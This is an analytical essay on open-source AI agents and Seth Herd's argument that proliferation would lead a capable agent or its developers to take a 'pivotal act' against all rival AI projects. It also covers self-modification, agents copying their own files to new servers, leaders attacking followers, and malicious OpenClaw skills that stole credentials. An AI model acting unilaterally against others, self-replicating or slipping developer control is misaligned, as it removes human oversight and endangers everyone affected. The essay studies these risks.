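# Many Open-Source AI Agents: Modular Development, Self-Modification and the Argument for a Pivotal Act

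## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and carry out a task, using tools and memory. Anyone with modest programming skill can build one from publicly available parts, and some agents can alter their own instructions and code. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether this makes advanced AI more dangerous or less. According to one argument from 2023, so many people will have powerful agents that whoever first has a sufficiently capable one will use it to stop all the others.

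The argument comes from an exchange between two writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In June 2023 Stephen Fowler published "Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns", an essay about large language models (LLMs) inside a scaffold, the ordinary code, prompts, memory and tools that make a model an agent. Several authors had just argued that such systems were comparatively safe because they communicate their plans in plain English. Fowler agreed that this was an advantage but raised other concerns. He wrote that people were developing scaffolds in the open, and that programmers, many of whom treated safety as secondary, would copy and extend whichever versions acted most effectively on their own. The English inside an agent might not mean the same thing to the model as to a human reader. A scaffold also divides an agent into modules, parts that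 can be replaced without rebuilding the rest, which would make it easier for an agent outside human control to modify itself.

Fowler assumed throughout that scaffolding is a plausible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He called this a very strong assumption. In the discussion under the essay, he gave perhaps a 5 to 25 percent chance that better scaffolding would produce AGI, or at least a self-improving "seed" of it.

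Seth Herd replied that he agreed with nearly all of this. He wrote that open-source development, self-modification and modularity would speed progress and lead to a "more massively multipolar scenario", which he found "hugely dangerous". A multipolar scenario is a future in which many independent parties control AI of comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Herd added the argument's conclusion in a parenthesis, writing that he suspected a superhuman agent, its developers or both would "pretty quickly choose to perform some sort of pivotal act", a single action that ends the danger from all other AI projects.

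Herd was not arguing against building such agents. He described his overall view as "relative optimism" because he thought language model agents were so much easier to align than other practical kinds of AGI that this outweighed the drawbacks of faster progress and a multipolar world. Later in the same discussion, he still gave a vague 50 percent chance of failure. Fowler recalled that when he first saw the design of one early agent, he wished nobody had thought of it.

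### How a language model agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone sends the earlier text again. The scaffold makes up for this with a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command on the user's computer. The scaffold runs any requested tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

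Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, illustrates the loop with a small job. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file, auth.ts. (A test here is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and the scaffold returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. With both in the prompt, it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. The model then reports the repair without requesting a tool, and the loop ends. The user never specifies which files to read or in what order, since each step follows from the result of the one before.

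A developer can also use the scaffold to block certain tools, require a person's approval for others, or cap the number of turns. A cap of two would have stopped this agent before it edited anything. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model replies without requesting a tool.

The model can do a job this short without writing out a plan. For longer jobs, Codex offers it a tool for writing and updating a list of steps, which then stays in the prompt. The prompt thus serves as short-term memory, and it grows with every round. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that one call to the model can handle. To avoid this, Bolin explains, once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

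Anything that must last beyond a session goes into files, which the scaffold loads into the prompt in the next session. Changing those files therefore changes how the agent behaves in later sessions, while the model stays the same. Self-modification is when an agent makes a lasting change to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or model.

### Open code and open weights

People call an agent "open-source" when its scaffold code or its model weights are public, and a developer can publish either without the other. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. If a developer releases them, anyone can download, run and alter the model.

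Codex CLI is an example of open code without open weights. OpenAI publishes the program's source code but keeps its Codex models on its own servers. Users can change the address to which the program sends prompts, so they can connect it to any other model served through the same interface. A company can also do the opposite, by building an open-weight model into an agent whose code it keeps secret.

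The distinction affects who can shut an agent down. A company that hosts a closed model can refuse to serve an agent that misbehaves, although the agent's owner may then switch to another provider. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Fowler's essay was specifically about open code. He contrasted the secrecy around OpenAI's best models with the public development of the scaffolds built around them.

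### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The agents that Fowler and Herd had in mind were a few months old. AutoGPT appeared in March 2023 and was the first viral demonstration of an autonomous agent, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for classifying agents. Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI at about the same time. According to Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023), each used OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop that broke a goal into subtasks, set their order, worked on them using other software and judged when each was done well enough.

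Herd was struck by how little effort this took. BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all of the code. The results were limited and error-prone. Somebody gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT, which Herd thought "too stupid to get very far". He expected an internet full of such bots within a year. In a later comment he conceded that progress had been somewhat slower, partly because models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had expected and partly because agents without vision had trouble reading web pages.

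OpenClaw brought agents to people who do not program. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it took its present name in late January 2026, after Anthropic objected to an earlier one that played on "Claude". Users send it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar service, and a program that runs continuously on their own computer carries them out. Li and colleagues report that the project gained 60,000 stars (bookmarks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code) within four days of the last renaming. By late April it had more than 360,000 stars, the most of any software project on GitHub, and over 1,800 contributors. Its public marketplace offered more than 40,000 skills, which are shareable packages of instructions and code that each give an agent a new ability. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and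 Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0 followed at the end of August, with changes to installation, memory, skills and security, among other things.

OpenClaw runs the same kind of loop as Codex and limits a single run to 48 hours by default, according to *Agent loop* in the project's documentation. It works with Claude, GPT, Gemini or a model on the user's own machine. OpenClaw agents differ mainly in a folder of text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and boundaries, USER.md the user's preferences, and MEMORY.md facts and decisions worth keeping. There is also a separate log for each day and a folder of skills. Agents add to this setup as they work. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by an academic group that ran several, describes them installing tools they needed, fixing bugs and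 writing down what they learned.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, puts the size of these files at about 50 KB, or roughly 8,000 words of English. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. To run, the agent also needs the OpenClaw program, which anyone can download, and access to a model. An owner can move an agent to another computer by copying the folder and pointing a new installation at it, but passwords and past conversations are stored elsewhere and need to be copied separately.

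OpenClaw agents can act without receiving a message because a scheduler starts them every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents post and people watch, made use of this scheduler. Matt Schlicht launched the site on January 28, 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site, explains that an agent joined when its owner installed Moltbook as a skill. The skill's instructions had the agent add a step to its checklist to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. From then on, the agent looked at the feed every half hour and sometimes posted or commented, with no reward for doing so.

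*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It is unclear how much of this the agents produced unprompted. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it was hard to tell where a given post fell between human forgery and something roughly spontaneous. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

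### The argument in seven steps

Herd's comment was only a few lines long and left some of the reasoning unstated. In full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Very many parties can build and run capable agents. The spread of a capability to more and more independent parties is called proliferation. Herd had already predicted in April 2023 that anyone would be able to start up a "dumb AGI", and that the commercially available ones would get smarter over the years.

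2. Shared parts speed progress. When one developer builds a better memory module or a useful skill, others can copy it and start from there.

3. Modular agents can easily change themselves. Fowler's examples were modest: an agent notices that its memory runs on the starter version of a database service, or rewrites its own prompts. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next gain easier to find.

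4. When agents copy and vary, selection favours the ones that spread. In Fowler's version human programmers do the copying, so the trait that counts is "having humans fork your code", whatever those programmers believe they are choosing. (To fork code is to copy it and develop the copy separately.) In the 2026 version of eggsyntax, agents copy their own files to new servers.

5. Many owners of such agents make disaster likely. This is meant to cover agents with intent alignment, which reliably try to do what their owners want, since some owners will want to do harm. In April 2023 Herd also relied on offence dominance, a state of technology in which attacking is cheaper or more reliable than defending.

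6. Lesser measures will not prevent the disaster. Laws, treaties, better defences and surveillance all count as lesser measures here. Herd's comment in June did not mention them. Two months earlier, the same fears had led him to one of them: very strong global monitoring, including the breaking of all encryption.

7. So a capable agent or its developers would, or should, perform a pivotal act.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Most of the support for its conclusion comes from the premises that very many parties can run capable agents, that this makes disaster likely and that nothing milder than a pivotal act will prevent it. The premises about shared parts, self-modification and selection add that there is less time to act and that the agents are harder to predict. If one of these last three were false, the argument would be weaker but could still hold. It would fail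 if the sixth premise, that nothing milder will work, were false, because an effective treaty or defence would remove the reason for a pivotal act.

Saying that someone "would" carry out a pivotal act is also different from saying that they "should". Herd wrote "would", which is a prediction about what an agent or its developers will choose to do once they are able. The prediction could come true even if disaster was never likely, as long as those able to act believed it was. It could also fail when the danger was real, because nobody had the means or the will to act. "Should" would be a recommendation, which requires the danger to be real and some reason to think that the act would succeed and do less harm than it prevented. A person can hold either view without the other, for example by expecting a pivotal act while thinking it a terrible idea.

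Herd's phrase also leaves open who decides. Developers who order a pivotal act choose on behalf of everyone else. If an agent acts without an order, its developers may have lost control of it, or it may be pursuing a goal they gave it without foreseeing the consequences.

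## How many parties can run capable agents

The argument's first premise is that very many parties can build and run capable agents. Testing this premise requires counting those parties, and the total depends on whether one counts agents, models, or the people and organisations that decide what the agents do.

### What makes a scenario multipolar

In a multipolar scenario, many independent parties have AI of comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a superintelligent machine or a world government.

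The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count slightly differently in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, because they count AI systems. They call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it, and multipolar if several do so by cooperating or fighting. That makes sense for the systems they have in mind, which seek power for their own goals. But when agents reliably follow their owners' instructions, the owners are the parties to count. An agent that nobody controls any longer also counts as a party.

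A company that runs a million copies of a single model is one decision-maker if it can redirect or stop all of them. If its AI is also far stronger than anyone else's, the company may be a singleton. The copies would become separate parties only if they began to pursue different goals and the company could no longer stop them.

A thousand owners who all depend on one model are harder to classify as one party or many. Each decides what their own agent does from day to day. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off any owner, or change how all thousand agents behave with one update. If the owners have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and the owners are independent. Their agents still share the model's weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. And if the model had some hidden aim of its own, the thousand agents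 might behave more like one party than a thousand.

A world in which two states have equally powerful systems is better described as bipolar than multipolar. It is not a singleton, since neither state can dictate to the other. The difference between bipolar and multipolar matters because two governments can negotiate with and watch each other far more easily than thousands of owners can. Herd worried about a "massively" multipolar world, in which one reckless owner among a great many is enough to cause a disaster.

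| Case | Agents | Models | Independent decision-makers | Multipolar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million copies | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A thousand owners use a model on its developer's servers | At least 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 in daily use, but 1 can cut off the rest | No, as long as the developer can cut them off |
| A thousand owners have downloaded the same model | At least 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Yes, if they have comparable computing power |
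| Two states have equal systems | Any number | 2 | 2 | Bipolar |

Only independent decision-makers count as separate parties, so the number of agents can be misleading. About 185,000 agents were active on Moltbook, but one person can own several, and any owner whose agent used Claude, GPT or Gemini depended on one of three companies.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open weights make an agent's owner independent of the model's developer, so the premise depends heavily on how good open-weight models are. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, Llama 2 70B was the first open model to approach the best models of the day. Meta was about to release it when Herd wrote his comment in June 2023.

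In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each major open-weight model was behind closed models when its weights became public. The count starts on the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

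On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot had trained without material on cyberattacks to limit misuse. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

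Other measures give somewhat different figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis from June 2026, finds that the gap varies by release, from a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a high of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

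The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. If so, the widely quoted indices may understate how far open models trail on unfamiliar work.

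The newsletter Interconnects predicts "perpetual catch-up" for open models, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Proliferation would still be a concern, since open models would eventually acquire each capability even if they always lagged behind.

### What it takes to run a leading open model

Anyone can download the weights for free, but running a leading model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed weights would need 18 of them. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent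 it.

Most users instead pay a hosting company for each request. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared list prices and scores on another Artificial Analysis index as of September 1. The four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much. An open model also scored within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price.

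A host of an open model can turn a customer away, just as the developer of a closed model can, but the customer can take the same model to another host or rent the chips directly. Cutting somebody off from an open model would require every host and every chip owner to cooperate.

Users of open models still depend on a small number of companies for the next generation. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can run and alter these models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch, and few could afford to. If the companies stopped publishing weights, existing models would remain in circulation but fall behind the frontier.

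### Computing power and unreleased models

Two parties with the same model can differ enormously in power, because the one with more chips can run more agents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, from satellite images and other evidence, that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts this at about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. An owner with 18 H100s would have about 1/4,500 of Horinger's computing power and 1/64,000 of Colossus 2's.

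The supply of new chips is just as uneven. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. This memory is a scarce component of AI chips, and Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much computing power from new chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still give it about 100 times as much computing power.

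Very many parties can run an agent close to the frontier in skill, but very few can run as many of them as the largest companies can. The evidence therefore supports the premise if it means that many parties can run capable agents, but not if it means that many parties already have comparable power. The number of parties that can run a skilled agent is what matters for harms that one such agent can cause, while computing power matters much more in a contest over who dictates to whom.

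Unreleased models widen the gap further. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before Anthropic released it, and judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Raschka measures each lag from the closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Fable 5.1 also existed for 47 days before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag in early December grows to about 140 days when measured against Anthropic's internal work.

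Outsiders cannot easily check how large the private lead is. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators much more internal information but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

### What a lag means in practice

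A follower's lag in months is a poor guide to what its agents can do, but METR's time horizons help translate the lag into capability. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, has an agent attempt each one six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 percent.

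The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

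*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

Suppose open models follow the same curve some number of months behind, written L. Their horizon is then

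27 × 2^(−L/3.6) hours.

For a lag of six months, the exponent is −1.67 and the horizon is about 8.5 hours, roughly a full working day for a human expert. Other lags give the following results.

| Lag | Basis for the lag | Implied horizon of open models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's measure | 15 hours |
| 4 months | Average for 2026, by Epoch AI's index | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | About the lag of Amazon Ergo | 8.5 hours |
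| 10 months | Upper estimate from private benchmarks | 4 hours |

Six months later, the open models in the example reach a horizon of 27 hours, while the closed models have reached about 86. The closed models' horizon is always 3.2 times as long, and the difference in hours keeps growing. But the open models still reach every level six months after the closed ones, so a fixed lag delays the spread of any given capability without preventing it.

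The example assumes that both groups improve at the same rate. On earlier METR data, Mozilla found that open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, so the gap was closing. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, meaning closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same lag means closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long, because models improve more each month.

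The example also applies a lag from general indices to METR's mostly software-related tasks, and it treats 27 hours as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the open models' horizon anywhere from 4 to 20 hours, instead of 8.5. It would shift the closed models' horizon by the same factor, so the ratio between them would not change.

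However, equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports comparing horizons of several hours by their ratio.

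A more serious doubt is whether horizons on tidy test tasks carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, both open and closed models are much less useful than the example suggests. Any dangerous level of ability would then be further off, but followers could still reach it after the leader.

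### Whether a short lead can be decisive

One objection is that followers may never matter, because the leader could use even a short lead to put itself beyond challenge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when this would happen. The first powerful AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival prepares a defence as soon as it can. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

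The rival thus must defend faster than the leader attacks, by enough to make up for its late start. The time either takes to become powerful doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, a single winner is almost certain with an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent.

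Kimi's lag of 93 days would be decisive in this model unless an attack took more than three months. But the leader's closest rival is normally another company with closed models, whose lag is shorter. The leader would have to defeat that company too, and every other party able to resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that larger numbers favour defence, especially when no AI can be sure that it is the first. However, the leader satisfies the inequality more easily against parties that are further behind, so a thousand owners of older models might add less protection than one close competitor.

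The lead may also grow if better models speed up research mainly for the company that has them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. How far self-improvement can take a leader is disputed.

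The reply to this objection is that some dangers depend on what an agent can do, even if someone else has a better one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could cheaply turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did not need to be the best model to do this. Similarly, if agents became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, a figure chosen purely for illustration, closed models would get there in about seven months on METR's trend, and open models, if six months behind, in about thirteen.

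The threshold could rise. Defenders with access to the leader's models could repair weaknesses in the months before others catch up, so an ability that was dangerous when the leader reached it might do less harm by the time everyone has it. The reply also assumes that the leader won't interfere with the followers. If the leader could stop them within those six months, they would never reach the threshold, and expecting them to reach it otherwise gives the leader a reason to try.

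## Building agents from shared parts

An owner who cannot get a better model can still improve an agent, because developers keep publishing better tools, memory systems and skills. The argument's second premise is that this sharing speeds progress. The size of this effect depends on how easily a part made for one agent fits into another. Sharing also spreads faulty parts.

### Modularity, openness and division into parts

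A stable interface makes a module replaceable by fixing what it receives and what it returns. For instance, a memory module might have to accept notes and later return the ones relevant to the current task. Any module that does both will fit, whether it keeps the notes in a text file or a large database.

*AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 16 published agents, sorting their parts into four slots: planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. Every planning module takes a task, along with any feedback on earlier attempts, and returns a list of subtasks, so one agent's planner can work with another's memory. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which covers agents that write software, uses a different division, with a separate slot for subagents, which each handle part of a job. The language model is also a module if the scaffold can send its prompts to a different model,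 as Codex CLI can.

An agent can have distinct parts without being modular. If the planner depends on exactly how the memory stores its notes, a new memory module will break it. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the parts of a coding agent one at a time. They wrote a scaffold from scratch because many existing ones tied design choices together in ways that made them hard to vary separately.

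Openness is separate from modularity. ChatGPT and Claude accept tools made by outsiders, although their weights are secret. Public code, on the other hand, can be so tangled that nobody can reuse a piece of it. Other people can copy a part of an open agent, and if the agent is also modular, they can use that part without the rest. Replaceable parts also make it easier for an agent to change itself and for people to inspect it.

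### How an improvement reaches other agents

Suppose ten kinds of agent each need to use 50 services, such as calendars and databases. If every agent needs its own connection to every service, developers must write 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they only have to add support for it once to each agent and each service, or 60 times in total. The main protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools that any agent supporting the protocol can use.

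Outside developers can give agents new abilities before the large companies do. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

Skills need even less infrastructure to spread, since each is just a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The model compares the task with a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when the skill seems relevant. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had collected 3.8 million skill files from 282,200 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Half of the files were exact copies of another file. Skills have no central registry,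 so developers mostly copy the folders from one repository to another.

Developers can also fork a whole agent. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw and found that the changes were mostly to security, how the agent carries out tasks, and where it runs. Their developers could focus on these changes and reuse the rest of OpenClaw unchanged.

Copying a skill takes seconds, so an improvement can reach other developers within days, but most adopters take longer. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used GitHub's dated change histories to reconstruct 2.2 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill. New skills reached few of their eventual adopters in the first week and took weeks to reach most of them. One skill with guidelines for web design reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies, but most adoptions led to no further copies. Almost all copies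 came from a few repositories, usually as whole collections of skills.

### What developers are sharing

Stein's study covers 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, a public registry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rejected entries that were not servers, leaving 19,388 of 73,338 candidates. The same model sorted the tools by purpose, and human experts checked samples of its work.

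Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. The share of new servers that showed signs an AI agent had helped write them rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, so the supply of new parts depends less and less on how many programmers have time to write them.

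These figures don't measure how much agents use each tool, because a download is only an installation. Stein could match download counts to just 3,854 of the servers, and the counts leave out the ready-made tools in companies' own chatbots. Stein also recorded each server only once, so the study doesn't show how quickly users received improvements to a tool they already had.

### Why shared parts can speed progress

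Suppose an agent has five slots and developers have published four variants for each. These 20 parts allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 different assemblies, because the number of assemblies is the product of the number of variants in each slot. A developer who writes one more memory module adds 256 new assemblies, since the module can go with every combination of the other four slots.

Stable interfaces also let people combine improvements without working together. If five developers each improve a different slot, a sixth can use all five improvements. Without stable interfaces, the sixth would have to choose one of the five agents and redo the other four improvements.

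Shang and colleagues tested whether recombining agents' parts produces better agents. The parts of their 16 agents could be combined in 1,050 ways. A program searched these combinations with a language model's help and also wrote new modules. The agents it found scored on average 17.2 percent higher than the best human designs on six benchmarks. Some of that gain came from the new modules, but even a search that tried modules at random found agents that beat every hand-designed one on four of the six benchmarks.

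Adding skills can also improve an agent without retraining its model. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without carefully prepared skills on 87 tasks. The skills raised the success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and by 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the agent and model.

### Why the gains are smaller than the arithmetic suggests

Parts can interfere with one another. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent parts: planning, tool use, memory, instructions to reason step by step, and self-review. With a small Llama model answering questions that required several facts, tool use alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all five parts together scored 0.177. On school math problems, the best three parts got 43 percent right and all five got 24 percent.

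Many of the assemblies were nearly useless. All 16 assemblies without tool use scored below 0.1 on the question-answering test. In the first full run, the assembly with only tool use did better than all the others.

The interference was weaker in more capable models. With a larger Llama model, adding self-review to tool use raised the score instead of lowering it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the five-part agent did no worse than the simpler ones, but the four extra parts barely helped. The tasks had at most four steps, and Liu repeated only some of the small-model tests enough times to rule out luck. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

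Finding the good assemblies costs money. In 2024, Shang and colleagues put the cost of running one simple agent through a single benchmark at about $60. At that price, testing all 1,024 assemblies would cost about $61,000, and adding a sixth slot with four variants would quadruple that cost. A developer could instead start with one assembly and swap one part at a time, which would take 16 tests (the original plus three alternatives in each of five slots) and cost about $960.

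This shortcut is certain to find the best assembly only if no part's value depends on the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the result of removing a part holds only for the configuration tested, so combinations need their own tests. The shortcut may still be useful. In Liu's question-answering data, a formula that added a fixed amount for each part accounted for about 92 percent of the differences between assemblies, but some parts that did harm in one combination helped in another.

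More skills are not always better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, cites an earlier round of SkillsBench in which agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when given skills. The largest drop in success rate was 39.3 points, on the kind of task the model already did well and where the skill gave conflicting advice. Two or three focused modules raised scores by 18.6 points, but four or more raised them by only 5.9. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) also reports limited gains and some losses in tests on real software repositories.

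Published skills are also less varied than their number suggests. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, searched 137,470 skills for copies, including renamed and partly rewritten ones, and estimated that the set contained only 56,043 distinct ideas.

Finally, developers may add an ability through a scaffold, and a company may later train it into the model. The scaffolds of 2023 relied on getting models to reason step by step. Herd later conceded that progress had been slower, and one reason he gave was that models were weak at this kind of reasoning. In the same review of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he wrote that models needed special training to improve at it, starting with systems such as OpenAI's o1. He also noted that there had been more enthusiasm for building better models than better agents.

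Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents. They tested four open-weight models, three of them different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with and without a tool for keeping a written plan. The tool helped the weaker models solve more tasks. The stronger models solved about as many tasks without it, and it mainly lowered their cost.

This weakens the premise as Herd first meant it. Much of the progress since 2023 came from training, which few companies can afford, rather than from sharing scaffolds openly. Modularity still helps spread the results, since developers can put a better model straight into thousands of existing scaffolds. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether sharing keeps rivals level or one project can pull far ahead.

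### How faults spread

In February 2026, the security company Koi Security revealed a large campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and named it ClawHavoc. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the site. It found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign, SC Media reported. The skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. According to The Hacker News (2026), they stole the keys to cryptocurrency accounts and wallets, as well as passwords saved in browsers. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* later put the total at 1,184 or more malicious skills.

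An owner who installs many skills takes a small risk many times. If each skill has a probability *p* of being malicious, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* skills is malicious is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 30 skills with a 0.5 percent risk each, this is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14 percent.

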